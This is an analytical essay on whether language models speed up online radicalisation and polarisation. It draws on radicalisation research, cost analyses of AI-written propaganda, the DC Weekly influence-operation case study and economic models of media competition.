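# Do Language Models Accelerate Online Radicalisation? Cheap Opinion, AI Persuasion and Engagement Incentives

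## What does the claim that language models speed up radicalisation say?

A large language model (LLM) is a program, trained on large amounts of text, that writes text in reply to a request. Most people encounter LLMs as chatbots, which they can converse with. The best-known chatbot is ChatGPT, which the American company OpenAI released on 30 November 2022. A chatbot can write a newspaper column or a batch of forum comments in minutes, on almost any side of a question, at almost no cost. Radicalisation is the process by which a person comes to hold extremist beliefs and, in some cases, to support or commit violence. Researchers were studying online radicalisation well before chatbots arrived, mostly on social media and encrypted messaging networks.

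Researchers and commentators disagree about whether cheap machine-written opinion speeds that process up. Brady and Finkel's newspaper commentary, *Social media polarized us. AI is about to make it worse*, states the alarmed view in its title. *Don't Panic Yet*, a review of AI's part in the 2024 elections, treats much of the alarm about AI and voters as the latest in a series of panics over new technology. The disagreement arises partly because people who worry about language models and extremism mean at least three different things.

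### Three versions of the claim

In the simplest version of the claim, people deliberately use language models to fill the internet with extremist opinion. *AI Propaganda factories with language models* (2025) argues that individuals and small organisations can now run campaigns that used to need a well-resourced team. It also reports that invented personas at the political extremes stayed in character more consistently than moderate ones, perhaps because a clear ideology gives a model clearer instructions. If that holds generally, the most polarised voices are also the easiest to automate. In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) describe groups of AI agents that infiltrate online communities and fake agreement. That would be an influence operation, an organised and usually covert effort to shape opinion through false or coordinated accounts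 and outlets. Schroeder and colleagues add that the eventual impact depends on platforms, markets, media and politicians.

A second worry is that AI will produce a flood of bland opinion. *The smush* (Seth's Blog, 2026) argues that AI pulls most human expression towards the middle, making it better than the average of a generation ago but never as good as the best. In politics, this would mean an unlimited supply of competent, balanced, forgettable commentary that crowds out harder thinking. This is a complaint about the quality of thought. Linking it to radicalisation requires a further step, because readers who meet more middling opinion should, if anything, drift towards the middle.

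If anybody can get a decent moderate column for free, such a column has no market value, and human commentators who live on attention must offer something else. The result is a race to the edges. A short blog post, *The edges are more interesting*, welcomes a mild form of this, in which machines write the moderate opinion and people write what algorithms cannot. Journalism offers a precedent. According to Columbia Journalism Review's *Ideal filler*, news outlets turned to opinionated analysis once news had become a commodity and they were desperate to stand out. Crooked Timber (2023), an academic blog, describes how internet fame tempts people to become caricatures of themselves to keep their audience.

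All of those pressures can exist without language models, so the argument has to be that models strengthen them by making text easier to produce. It also assumes that being distinctive means being extreme, but a commentator can stand out through original reporting, local knowledge or jokes, and the edges that the blog post recommends are creative ones.

The versions make different predictions, so evidence against one may not weaken another. The extreme flood implies that machine-written opinion is more extreme than what people wrote before, while the race to the edges implies that it is dull and that the humans competing with it adopt a harsher tone. Proof that chatbots write cautiously and blandly would therefore count against the extreme flood but not against the race to the edges.

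### The chain from cheap text to extremism

Both routes to extremism have the same five steps: someone produces opinions with little effort, someone posts them, they attract attention, they change what people think, and the changed views develop into extremism.

Making commentary easier to produce matters only if the difficulty of writing it was holding people back. A large fall in the total money and labour needed for usable commentary, including checking it and running the accounts, would support this link if there were also signs that these demands used to limit people. The link fails if extremists always had more than enough to say and lacked only listeners. For the race to the edges, it is ordinary moderate commentary that must become easier to produce.

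Most of what people ask chatbots to write never appears in public, so the claim about posting needs its own evidence. If language models change what people post, the mix of opinions posted in public should have shifted after the models arrived, and shifted more where people use them heavily. If people use the models only to improve the grammar of what they would have posted anyway, the argument fails at this step. Testing the race to the edges would mean following the same human commentators over time to see whether they grow more extreme as machine text enters their field.

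The next link in the argument is that people read the new text, and their time for reading is limited. Platforms often rank posts by engagement, meaning clicks, replies, shares, likes and viewing time, so the relevant measure is what people see and respond to, not the number of posts. The link holds if extreme posts make up a growing share of what people view, and fails if the new material goes unread. *When fluency is free*, a forum essay, suggests that when plausible writing takes no effort to produce, readers fall back on friends, reputations and communities they already trust. That would hurt an unknown propagandist but help an extremist who already has a following.

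Many sceptics think the chain fails at the fourth link, changed opinion. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026) accepts that AI makes production easier for actors with few resources, but still expects durable change in public opinion at scale to remain difficult. Randomised experiments test this link most directly, and the last part of this section explains how to read them. The link would hold if exposure to the material changed people's minds noticeably and durably, and would fail if the effects were near zero or vanished within days.

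The fifth link has the least evidence, although it needs the most. A shift in someone's view of income tax is not evidence of extremism. Establishing the link would require showing that more people justify violence, join extremist groups or commit attacks, and that AI-written material caused the increase. In *Radicalisation in Closed Loops*, a study of chatbots for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, Dukić, Vela and Venkataramakrishnan (2026) take the danger seriously but note that limited data connect exposure to extremist topics with real-world action.

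Language models could also contribute to radicalisation by two other routes. A private conversation with a chatbot bypasses posting and the competition for attention, because the user is already paying attention. A flood of posts might also matter without persuading anyone, by changing what people believe others think. Sarkar and Hadfield warn that legislators and courts who consult social media may come to believe that opinion is more extreme than it is. In *Two-Pyramids Model of Radicalization to Terrorism*, McCauley and Moskalenko (2026) call for more study of how perceived mass opinion can encourage or discourage political violence. This may be the more plausible way for a flood of extreme posts to have an effect, since faking widespread support is easier than persuading many people. Evidence for it would be people overestimating support for an extremist cause after encountering fake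 accounts, and acting on that mistake.

### Radical belief and radical action

Dukić and colleagues define radicalisation as a process in which people adopt extremist ideologies or conspiracy theories, align their identity with them, and "in some cases" come to legitimise or support violence. That qualification matters because most later research has contradicted the older view of radicalisation as a conveyor belt from extreme ideas to attacks.

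In *Understanding Political Radicalization*, the psychologists McCauley and Moskalenko (2017) replace the conveyor belt with two separate pyramids, one for opinion and one for action. The opinion pyramid rises from people who do not care about a cause, to sympathisers who believe in it but do not justify violence for it, to people who justify violence, and finally to those who feel a personal moral duty to take up violence. The action pyramid rises from doing nothing, to legal activism, to illegal action, and finally to illegal action that targets civilians. People can skip levels in either pyramid, and a high place in one does not imply a high place in the other.

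Their case rests partly on the claim that ninety-nine per cent of people with radical ideas never act. In the polls they cite, at least five per cent of Muslims in the United States and Britain said that suicide bombing of civilians in defence of Islam was often or sometimes justified, which projects to about 50,000 adults in each country. Jihadist actors numbered perhaps in the hundreds. The ratio is rough and comes from one cause in two countries, but even if it were wrong several-fold, most people with radical ideas would still never act. People also join violent groups for revenge, for status, to escape their problems or out of love for a friend, and some of them acquire the ideology later or not at all.

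Online speech is a poor guide to who will act. Humam al-Balawi, the suicide bomber who attacked a CIA base in Khost, Afghanistan, posted jihadist rhetoric for months but took no action until Jordanian intelligence sent him to Pakistan, which gave him the opportunity. Moskalenko and McCauley (2021), in *QAnon*, found that the conspiracy theory posed a relatively small threat of radical action, although millions of Americans shared its beliefs and some followers were among those who stormed the US Capitol in January 2021. The model fits some cases less well. McCauley and Moskalenko concede that some lone attackers do seem to go from conviction to action without a group. These are socially connected people driven to violence by sympathy for victims.

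Even so, the spread of extremist beliefs could do serious harm. Suppose 50,000 people justify violence and language models increase that number by a fifth. If one in a hundred of the newcomers acted on that belief, the same rate as before, there would be 100 more violent actors. But the rate may not hold for people who were persuaded only by something they read, and who may have no grievance of their own, no militant friends and no means of attack.

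### Two kinds of polarisation

Polarisation differs from radicalisation in that it describes groups rather than individuals. Ideological polarisation means that the policy views of opposing groups move further apart. Affective polarisation means that dislike or hostility between the groups grows, whatever their policy views. *The Origins and Consequences of Affective Polarization in the United States* (Iyengar, Lelkes and colleagues, 2019) treats the two as distinct but connected, and notes that dislike can grow while differences over policy shrink.

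Researchers usually measure dislike with a "feeling thermometer", a survey question in which people rate each party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). They calculate affective polarisation by subtracting a person's rating of the other party from the rating of their own.

The two can diverge, as in an invented town whose residents are divided over a ring road. A survey asks them for their position on a scale from 0 (never build it) to 100 (build it now), and how warmly they feel towards each side.

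| Average answer | First survey | A year later |
|---|---|---|
| Opponents' position on the road | 40 | 25 |
| Supporters' position on the road | 60 | 75 |
| **Distance between positions** | **20** | **50** |
| Warmth towards own camp | 80 | 75 |
| Warmth towards the other camp | 20 | 45 |
| **Gap in warmth** | **60** | **30** |

Over the year the residents read up on the road and became surer of their views. They also attended civil public meetings. Ideological polarisation more than doubled, while affective polarisation halved. Had the council proposed a compromise route during a vicious mayoral race, ideological polarisation could have fallen and affective polarisation risen. Either could happen without anyone becoming an extremist. The pattern in the table could also occur with AI. Wang, Anbudurai and colleagues (2026) report a similar pattern on Reddit in *Large Language Models Polarize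 Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse*.

"Speed up" also implies a comparison with what would have happened without language models. In the American National Election Study, a long-running survey, the gap between how warmly people rated their own party and the other party grew from 22.64 degrees in 1978 to 40.87 in 2016, six years before ChatGPT. If the gap has kept growing since 2022, that is little evidence of a speed-up unless it has grown faster than it otherwise would have.

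### How to read a persuasion effect

Suppose researchers want to know whether a chatbot can persuade people to support a sugar tax. They ask 2,000 people to rate the tax from 0 (strongly against) to 100 (strongly in favour). Half of them, chosen at random, then talk to a chatbot that argues for the tax. The other half, the comparison group, talk to a chatbot about gardening. Afterwards everyone rates the tax again. If the average rating is 53 in the first group and 50 in the comparison group, the persuasion effect is three points.

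People who choose to discuss a sugar tax with a chatbot probably differ from people who do not, and random assignment removes that difference on average. The comparison group accounts for changes in opinion that would have happened anyway, such as those caused by a news story during the study. It also guards against regression to the mean, the tendency of people picked for extreme measurements to look less extreme when measured again. If researchers recruited only fierce opponents of the tax and had no comparison group, they would mistake some of this regression for a softening of opinion. Chance can still produce a difference between the groups. With 1,000 people in each group and an ordinary spread of answers (a standard deviation of 15 points), that difference would usually be no more than about 1.3 points, so a difference of three points would be hard to attribute to chance.

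Some studies count supporters instead of averaging ratings, and report the change in percentage points. A rise in support from 50 to 53 per cent is three percentage points, or a net gain of 30 supporters in every 1,000 people. A three-point shift on the rating scale is different because it can happen when every participant moves a little and nobody changes sides.

An average shift of three points can come about in very different ways. In a group of 100 people, everyone might move by three points, or ten might move by thirty while the rest stay put. It could also be that 55 people move up by ten points, 25 move down by ten, and the rest stay put.

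It also doesn't show whether people moved towards the extremes or towards the centre. Somebody who goes from 20 to 23 on a 100-point scale has become more moderate. AEI's *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion* describes an American experiment in which a chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Kamala Harris on a 100-point scale, so persuasion brought those voters slightly closer to the other side.

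People alarmed about radicalisation still have one good reply to the small average effects, which is that extremists are in the tails of the distribution. Suppose opinions follow a bell curve with an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 15, and only people above 90 count as extreme. That is about 38 people in 10,000. If everyone moves up by three points, a shift too small to notice in the average person, the number of extremists nearly doubles to about 68.

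The arithmetic is right, but it assumes that people near the edge change their views as easily as people in the middle, which there is reason to doubt. Argyle (2025), in *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence*, notes that partisanship, prejudice against other groups and views on highly moralised issues often resist change, while views on less prominent policies are more flexible. A high score on the scale also need not indicate extremism, since a 95 on a sugar tax means only strong support for the tax. To detect radicalisation, researchers would have to ask directly about extremist beliefs and violence, report the ends of the distribution as well as its average, and question the same people again weeks later.

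## How much cheaper has political commentary become, and what stays expensive?

Suppose a campaign wants a million 100-word comments, enough to put a hundred under each of 10,000 news stories. At three minutes a comment, people would need 50,000 hours to write them, or 25 years of full-time work for one person. Wages vary by country. *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations* (Musser, 2023) gives figures for Russian propaganda workers that range from $1.41 to $9.53 an hour. At the midpoint of $5.47, the million comments would cost about $273,500.

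Companies charge for language models by the token, a piece of text that averages about three-quarters of an English word, so a 100-word comment is about 133 tokens. A reasonable allowance for the instruction and the text being commented on is another 300 tokens of input. A million comments would therefore take 300 million tokens of input and 133 million of output. According to Franzen (2026), in *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models*, OpenAI launched GPT-6 Luna, a small and cheap model, at $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens. At those prices, the input costs $30 and the output about $67, for a total of about $97. With GPT-6 Sol, a stronger model priced at $2 and $10, the total would be about $1,930.

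So the human writers cost about 140 times as much as Sol and about 2,800 times as much as Luna. The allowance for input is a guess, but doubling it would add only $30 to the Luna bill.

### How fast the price is falling

From 30 July 2026, OpenAI charged $0.20 and $1.20 per million tokens for the previous version of Luna, so the same job would have cost about $220. Within eight weeks, the new version cut that cost by more than half.

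Over a longer period, Roodman and Bye, who work with the AI research group Epoch AI, estimate in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026) that the cost of reaching a given score on a benchmark, or standard test, has fallen about 13-fold a year. In one example, the cost of answering a PhD-level science question at 75 per cent accuracy fell from 30 cents to 0.04 cents in under 18 months. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates a smaller fall of five- to tenfold a year.

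Neither figure applies directly to political comment. Roodman and Bye used tests of mathematics, science and games, and they call benchmarks an imperfect proxy for what AI costs in the market. They also found that prices fall fastest when a capability is new, by about 75-fold a year, slowing to 4.7-fold a year two years later. Models have been able to write a passable political comment for years, so the slower rate is probably the better guide. A rough check supports this. In 2023 Musser recorded a price of $60 per million output tokens for GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model. At that price, writing the million comments would have cost about $8,000, compared with $67 using Luna three years later, a fall of roughly fivefold a year. Luna is also more capable, so the price of equal quality fell even faster.

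Further price cuts hardly matter for this kind of text, though. If the $97 bill fell to $7, the campaign would save about 16 hours' wages.

### When machines became cheaper than hired writers

Extremism researchers were worried about machine-written propaganda before its costs were clear. *The Radicalization Risks of GPT-3 and Advanced Neural Language Models* (McGuffie and Newhouse, 2020) tested GPT-3, which OpenAI had released two years before ChatGPT. Its predecessor, GPT-2, had needed hours of additional training to produce convincing extremist text, and each trained version was tied to one ideology and one style. GPT-3 could imitate several kinds of extremist writing from a few examples, and users needed no technical skill. McGuffie and Newhouse considered OpenAI's safeguards strong and worried more about copies of the technology without safeguards, which they thought could support "large-scale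 online radicalization and recruitment".

They examined the text itself and judged that it would pass for genuine in extremist communities. This is a finding about producing such text, and any conclusion about whether it would recruit people was an inference.

Musser quotes the summary of a 2020 workshop at which some participants thought that human labour "may still be more cost-effective" for disinformation, while others expected automation to be far cheaper than training and paying people. The doubts about automation were reasonable, because somebody has to read what the model produces and throw out the failures, and hired writers in low-wage countries were already cheap.

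Musser's cost model turns that disagreement into a formula. Using a language model, with a person checking every draft, is cheaper than writing by hand when

(w / (α × L) + IC) / p < w / L

Here w is the hourly wage and L is the number of posts a person can write in an hour, so w / L is the labour cost of one human-written post. The speed-up, α, is how many times faster a person can check a draft than write a post. IC is the model's cost per draft, and p is the share of drafts good enough to use. Dividing by p includes the cost of rejected drafts, so if half are usable, each published post costs as much as two drafts.

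Since the cost of generating a draft is tiny compared with wages, using a model saves money when α > 1/p, where α is how many times faster a person checks drafts than writes them and p is the share of drafts that are usable. Someone who checks drafts four times as fast as they write breaks even when one draft in four is usable.

Musser did not know the true values of the inputs, so he drew 10,000 random combinations from plausible ranges. On average, using the language model began to save money once about 25 per cent of its drafts were usable, with 95 per cent of the results between 12 and 51 per cent. A highly reliable model cut the cost of producing content by up to 70 per cent. If three-quarters of the drafts were usable, a campaign of ten million posts saved about $3 million, with a plausible range of $430,000 to $9.4 million.

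The weakest input is the speed-up, which Musser put at two to ten times based on studies of programmers using AI to complete code, because nobody had published measurements of how much it speeds up propagandists. The wages and output quotas come from a few reports and job advertisements, nearly all Russian. But the break-even point is low enough that, now that models write fluently, using them saves money even under pessimistic assumptions.

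The formula also changes the estimate for the million comments. The table below assumes that checking a draft takes 30 seconds, based on the midpoint of Musser's speed-up range, and that three in four drafts are usable.

| How the million comments are made | Hours of human work | Wages | Charge for GPT-6 Luna | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People write them all | 50,000 | $273,500 | none | $273,500 |
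| The model drafts, people check | 11,100 | $60,800 | $130 | about $60,900 |
| The model works unchecked | none | none | $97 | $97 |

If people check the text, the saving is about 78 per cent, and nearly all the remaining cost is the checkers' time. Without checking, the text costs almost nothing. How cheap commentary has become therefore depends mostly on whether its producer cares what it says. In 2023, a party or a newspaper with a reputation to lose still needed to review its text, but Musser notes that a campaign meant only to distract people could already run without review, because the quality of each post hardly mattered.

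Companies that run the models can make propaganda more expensive by catching and banning people who misuse them, but freely available models limit how much. Musser estimated that, if hired writers were the only alternative, a company would have to detect at least 4 per cent of individual outputs to drive a propagandist back to hiring them. Once a slightly worse model is free to download, the propagandist can switch to it, and monitoring adds at most about $740,000 to the cost of the ten-million-post campaign, roughly a quarter of what the language model saved.

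### Who was short of text?

The cost of writing seldom kept governments from running large online campaigns. Before ChatGPT was released, actors linked to Serbia and to Saudi Arabia had each posted about 17 million tweets, and those linked to Turkey about 15 million, according to Musser's estimates from Twitter's data on campaigns it had removed by the end of 2021. Some of these tweets came from crude automation, such as accounts that posted verses from the Quran, so language models could improve the quality of such campaigns without making them much cheaper.

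A small extremist group, by contrast, could not have afforded $273,500 for comments, but almost anyone can afford $97. The group may not need an account with an AI company either. *AI Propaganda factories with language models* reports that small models running on ordinary consumer hardware can maintain a consistent political persona, and that the design of the persona affects the output more than the choice of model. If that is right, withdrawing any one model would make little difference.

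The same study found that when personas had to counter an opponent's point, their replies stuck more closely to the assigned ideology and were more likely to contain extreme content. Arguing is the most labour-intensive kind of posting because each reply has to fit what the other person wrote, whereas a slogan can be pasted a thousand times. A model can keep arguing for a small fraction of a cent per reply. However, another language model scored the replies, with no human readers involved, and the personas were partisan by design, so a chatbot without such instructions may not drift the same way.

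Ordinary commentators have the least to pay for, since a writer who publishes openly needs no fake accounts. An 800-word opinion column is about 1,070 tokens, which costs around one cent to generate even with GPT-6 Sol. So competent moderate opinion has certainly become cheaper, as the race to the edges requires.

### A propaganda site before and after AI

These calculations describe what a propagandist could save. *Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) studies a real operation that switched to using a language model. DC Weekly, part of a Russian influence operation, presented itself as an American news site and had invented journalists. Until September 2023 it copied stories almost word for word from other outlets, mainly The Gateway Pundit, a right-wing American site, and the Russian state broadcaster RT. On 20 September it stopped copying and began publishing rewritten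 stories. One of the first included a notice, which the operators had evidently forgotten to delete, that OpenAI's GPT-3 had generated it.

That slip gave the researchers a date for the switch to AI, so they could compare the site's output before and after it. They collected 22,889 articles published between April and November 2023. Output had slumped in the two months before the switch, so they used the busier period before the slump as their baseline to avoid overstating the AI's effect. The site still published 2.4 times as many articles a day after the switch.

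The range of subjects seems to have widened too. Wack and colleagues scored each article by how evenly it was spread over 28 topics, and the average score rose from 0.29 to 0.45. But the score measures the mix of topics within each article, so a site that ran one single-topic article on each of the 28 subjects would score zero. The change in the site's sources is more convincing evidence. After the switch, the site drew on Fox News and a variety of Russian state media, using AI to translate, and in leaked instructions the operators asked for a particular slant, such as cynicism about NATO. Coverage of guns and crime also increased, even after the researchers allowed for the wars in Ukraine and Israel.

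A survey experiment with 880 American adults tested whether the larger output was less convincing. Participants read one of twenty articles about the invasion of Ukraine, ten from before the switch and ten from after it, and said how far they agreed with its main point. Both sets raised agreement substantially above the baseline. The older articles did slightly better, but the difference was small enough to be chance, and readers found the site equally credible in both periods. The operators had more than doubled their output with no detectable loss or gain in persuasiveness, though the survey measured agreement only straight after a single reading.

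Wack and colleagues acknowledge that something else, such as the operation's staffing or budget, may have changed at the same time, and they had no information about its costs. The case is also hard to treat as a test of cheap writing because, before the switch, the site copied its articles instead of paying writers, and copying costs even less than a language model. AI seems to have added wording that a search engine could not trace and the ability to turn a mainstream story into a partisan one. A site that can do that has many more stories to choose from, which may explain the extra volume better than any saving in labour.

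### Accounts, reach and attention

Russia's best-known operation of the 2010s suggests that much of the work in an influence operation lies outside writing. According to *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*, the Internet Research Agency had a team of 400 people producing almost 1,000 items a week at the height of its campaign around the 2016 American election, or two or three items per person. Either the count leaves out much of what they wrote, or the team spent most of its time on other things. The agency spread its material over 470 pages, accounts and groups, and reached an estimated 126 million people on Facebook. Researchers still dispute what effect the campaign had.

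The savings Musser describes apply only to content, and he points out that maintaining a large network of fake accounts often costs more than producing what they post. A new account has no followers and no history, and a platform that detects the network can wipe out months of work in an afternoon. If upkeep takes two-thirds of an operation's budget, even free text saves only the remaining third.

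AI does reduce some of these costs. DC Weekly's rewritten articles served mainly to make the site look like a working newsroom, so that its occasional fabrications would seem to come from a real outlet. After journalists exposed it, the operation quickly put up several similar sites. A persona that always stays in character should also make a fake account easier to run, although *AI Propaganda factories with language models* suggests that such unnatural consistency could help platforms spot it.

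Getting articles read is harder than producing them. CyberScoop reported that Doppelganger, a Russian network, published some articles that looked machine-written, though analysts could not confirm that they were. Many accounts posted the network's articles, but the analysts saw at most a handful of views per post. By contrast, tens of thousands of social media users, including members of the US Congress, repeated a false DC Weekly story that Ukraine's president had bought luxury yachts. Wack and colleagues describe the site's successful fabrications as carefully crafted, and the operation spread them through a wider network of outlets and accounts. The site's thousands of routine articles had no comparable success.

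Music shows the gap between supply and attention on a larger scale. In October 2026, the streaming service Deezer reported in *AI music toggle lets users filter content* that it was receiving nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, more than half of all uploads on peak days. Those tracks made up only 1 to 3 per cent of streams. That share overstates their audience, because up to 85 per cent of their streams in 2025 were fraudulent. If the same proportion held in 2026, genuine streams of AI tracks would be under half a per cent of the total.

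The comparison makes the sceptics' case look a little stronger than it is. A day's uploads compete with decades of existing music, whereas most political comments compete only with others from the same day. Deezer also labels AI tracks and keeps them out of its recommendations, which partly explains their small share. Machine-written posts could get a much larger share on a social media feed that ranks posts by engagement and does not filter them out. Propagandists can also pay for reach, and the price of tokens has little effect on what that costs. They can buy advertising, which campaigns judge by the cost per persuaded voter, or use networks that pay people to post.

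## Why might cheap opinion push politics towards the extremes?

A language model writes a radical column for the same price as a moderate one, so low prices alone give no reason to expect more extremism. Theorists therefore look at how people would respond. Writers might move away from the positions a free competitor offers, and politicians, platforms and propagandists might use cheaper persuasion in ways that divide the public.

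### Writers who lose the middle

Economists often study competition by placing sellers and customers along a line. The same method shows what the race to the edges requires.

Suppose 1,000 readers are spread evenly along a political scale from 0 (far left) to 100 (far right), ten per point, and each prefers commentary close to their own position. A columnist at 50 has all 1,000 readers because there is nothing else to read. Then a chatbot starts supplying columns at 50 for free. The columnist charges for a subscription, which readers dislike as much as ten points of political distance.

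A columnist who stays at 50 loses every reader, because the chatbot offers the same views without the fee. Moving to 55 doesn't help, because the columnist is still not the ten points closer to any reader that would justify paying. At 61, the columnist wins every reader to the right of 60.5, or 395 people. Moving further right loses readers, leaving 350 at 70 and 250 at 90, so the columnist becomes only mildly partisan.

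The pressure to move grows if the chatbot covers more of the scale. Suppose it will argue any position from 20 to 80 but refuses to go beyond. The columnist must then move to 91, where only 95 readers are left. If the chatbot will argue any position, the columnist faces competition everywhere and no longer has a reason to move. The push towards the extremes is therefore strongest when models cover most of the spectrum but refuse the ends. Commercial chatbots with safeguards are closer to that case than freely downloadable models are.

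A columnist can also offer something the chatbot lacks, such as original reporting or first-hand experience of working in a hospital. The last two rows of the table show what happens if readers value this as much as having a columnist 15 points closer to them politically. The mirror-image positions on the left do equally well.

| What the free chatbot supplies | What the columnist adds | Best position | Readers |
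|---|---|---|---|
| Views at 50 | Opinion only | 61 | 395 |
| Any view from 20 to 80 | Opinion only | 91 | 95 |
| Any view at all | Opinion only | None | 0 |
| Views at 50 | Reporting | 50 | 1,000 |
| Any view from 20 to 80 | Reporting | 76 | 290 |

Against a chatbot that only writes from the centre, reporting attracts 605 more readers than opinion does, so it is profitable if it costs less than the revenue from 605 subscriptions. Against the more flexible chatbot, reporting attracts only 195 more readers than opinion, and the reporter still does best by leaning to one side. A columnist who can't afford to report moves away from the centre in both cases.

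The result depends largely on whether a machine can copy what the writer adds. In *Content for Content's Sake*, the programmer Ronacher (2026) complains that AI-assisted "remixes" of interesting software projects appear within hours, and that low-effort machine-written posts attract attention they don't deserve. He is describing his own inbox and feeds, but the point applies to journalism. If a chatbot summarises an investigation minutes after it appears, readers have less reason to pay for the original. Extreme opinion is no safer from copying, because models consistently stay in character as extreme personas.

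Anyone can ask a chatbot for a column from a particular point of view, but some models of the market assume that people can't steer the AI at all. *Content Platform GenAI Regulation via Compensation* (2026) assumes that creators who use AI get a random draw from its usual output, regardless of their own tastes, while writing by hand costs money. People with unusual views then have to write for themselves. The assumption may fit careless use of a chatbot.

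### Specialised is not the same as extreme

Liu and Zhu (2026) use a fuller model in *AI Information Synthesis and Content Polarization* and reach a milder conclusion. In it, outlets divide limited space between facts that every reader values and material that suits a particular audience. The facts help an outlet attract readers who don't quite share its outlook. Those readers are the first to switch to a reliable AI summary, so the outlet no longer has a reason to cater for them and concentrates on its core audience.

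Their formulas can be applied to a market with two outlets, where readers care equally about the common facts and about the angle that suits them. Without AI, each outlet gives 71 per cent of its space to common facts. An AI that synthesises the available information correctly less than 42 per cent of the time attracts no readers, though it may force the outlets to cut their prices. An AI that does so 70 per cent of the time takes enough readers to reduce the share of common facts to about 50 per cent. With four outlets, the share falls only from 55 to 50 per cent, because competition has already made them specialise. In *Media Competition and Social Disagreement*, Perego and Yuksel (2022) had found that competition has this effect in a model without AI.

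Liu and Zhu call the outcome content polarisation, but none of their outlets adopts a more extreme position. A left-wing magazine stays as left-wing as before but prints less that would interest readers who aren't left-wing. Its readers and those of a right-wing rival would have fewer facts in common, which could make politics harder to conduct even if nobody became an extremist.

Outlets can also set themselves apart by making their reporting worse. In *Manufactured Ignorance* (Jann and Schottmüller, 2025), readers start with no political bias, and outlets deliberately make their reporting less informative so that readers can't easily swap one for another. This lets outlets charge more and leaves the public ignorant and fragmented.

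There appears to be no direct evidence that commentators have become more extreme because AI took over moderate commentary. The closest evidence concerns news publishers, and it mostly suggests a preference for more original reporting. The Reuters Institute's *Journalism, media, and technology trends and predictions 2026* (2026) surveyed 280 media leaders in 51 countries and territories. The share who wanted more focus on original investigations and on-the-ground reporting exceeded the share who wanted less by 91 percentage points. For general news, which many expected chatbots to turn into a commodity, the share who wanted less focus exceeded the share who wanted more by 38 points.

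These are only intentions, and few executives would say in a survey that they planned to become more partisan. According to Newman's *Publishers focus on distinctiveness and trust*, publishers were asked what would be "more or less important for newsrooms to focus on". Three-quarters of them also wanted their staff to behave more like online creators. That could mean more personal reporting, or more journalists who depend on a personal following and are tempted to caricature.

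There are some early signs of the change in audience that Liu and Zhu predict. They cite figures from Piano, a subscription software company, for hundreds of publisher sites in 2025. Search traffic fell by 36 per cent and total audience by 9 per cent, while the average remaining search visitor brought in 31 per cent more revenue from new subscriptions. Casual readers seem to have left first, but the figures don't show whether the sites' politics changed.

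### Rulers who gain from an even split

Politicians might also want a divided public. *Polarization by Design* (Kunievsky, 2025) models what distribution of opinion a ruling group would choose if it had to use resources to change people's views. In each period, the group wants one of two policies and needs at least half the public to support it, but it doesn't know which policy it will want next.

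Suppose getting the right policy is worth 1 to the group, and changing public support costs k times the square of the shift. The group won't pay more than 1, so the largest shift it will pay for is 1/√k. That is 20 percentage points when k is 25 and 50 percentage points when k is 4.

Suppose only 20 per cent of the public supports the policy the group wants. The group needs a shift of 0.3 to reach half. At k = 25 this costs 25 × 0.09 = 2.25, so the group doesn't try to change opinion. At k = 4 it costs 0.36, so the group raises support to 50 per cent and stops there, because more support would cost money and bring no benefit.

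That calculation ignores the future. A group that plans ahead may pay to make its own policy less popular in case it later changes its mind. Say 80 per cent of the public backs what the group wants today, k is 4, and there is an even chance that the group will want the opposite next year. Lowering support from 80 to 50 per cent next year would cost 0.36, so the expected cost of waiting is 0.18. If the group instead lowers support to 70 per cent now, it pays 0.04 today and expects to pay 0.08 next year, a total of 0.12. At k = 25, acting early is too expensive and the group does nothing.

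In Kunievsky's model, a single ruling group never moves opinion away from an even split over a long period, and it moves opinion towards one faster as persuasion gets cheaper. "Polarised" here means evenly split, however extreme or mild the two sides are. By this measure, a town divided 50–50 over the colour of its buses is as polarised as possible, even if nobody cares much, and a country that unanimously supports expelling a minority is not polarised at all. The model also leaves out hostility between the two sides, so it can't show whether the split would make people hate each other.

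The model's k is the cost of changing people's minds, which may fall much more slowly than the cost of producing text. If readers ignore most political messages, being able to post a million comments for free might barely lower k.

The result also changes in the version with two rival groups, which alternate in office and always want opposite policies. An even split is dangerous for the current leader because the rival can easily overturn it, so the leader may prefer to build a majority that is too large to reverse.

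Suppose a leader's preferred policy has 60 per cent support, and the leader has an even chance of still wanting that policy when the rival takes over. If k is 100, the rival would have to spend 1 to bring support down to half, which would use up the whole benefit of doing so. The majority is already safe, so the leader spends nothing. If k falls to 25, the rival could reverse the majority for only 0.25. The leader therefore spends 0.25 to raise support to 70 per cent, where a reversal would again cost the rival 1, so cheaper persuasion leaves the public less divided.

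If k falls to 4, only unanimous support would deter the rival. Reaching it would cost the leader 0.64, more than the expected gain of 0.5, so the leader stays at 60 per cent and the rival may pull support down to 50 per cent. In Kunievsky's long-run simulations with two rivals, very cheap persuasion also leads to an even split, because neither side can protect a majority.

Both versions of the model give the group in power far more influence over opinion than the opposition has. This fits a country where the government controls the media. The model is less useful where several parties, newspapers and campaign groups use the same cheap tools at once, because their efforts may partly cancel out.

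### Platforms that sell political advertising

Competition between parties can also worsen polarisation. *AI and Social Media* (Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Siderius, 2025) models an online platform, its users and the parties competing for their votes. Polarisation in the model is ideological, first among voters and then among parties, and does not mean an even split.

They describe two routes to that outcome. In the social media channel, the platform uses AI to recommend whatever keeps people engaged, so users see fewer views that challenge their own. Voters' views move further apart, and the parties follow them. In the digital advertising channel, party competition leads the platform to earn its money from targeted advertisements instead of subscriptions, and the advertisements polarise voters further. When one party dominates, these effects don't arise, and the platform earns more from subscriptions.

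The AI in this argument chooses and targets material, and would do so even if people wrote all of it. Language models would strengthen the advertising channel if parties had been running the same advertisement everywhere because they couldn't afford to write a version for each group. Language models would add less to the social media channel, since the large platforms already had more posts than anyone could read. Both channels also depend on targeted messages persuading people and on feeds hiding opposing views. These are assumptions of the theoretical model, so it can't prove them.

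### Faking a majority

Propagandists may not need to win an argument if they can make people believe that everyone else already agrees with them. Schroeder and colleagues call this "synthetic consensus" in a January 2026 article in *Science*, and argue that people adjust their opinions to match their peers' views more than the evidence.

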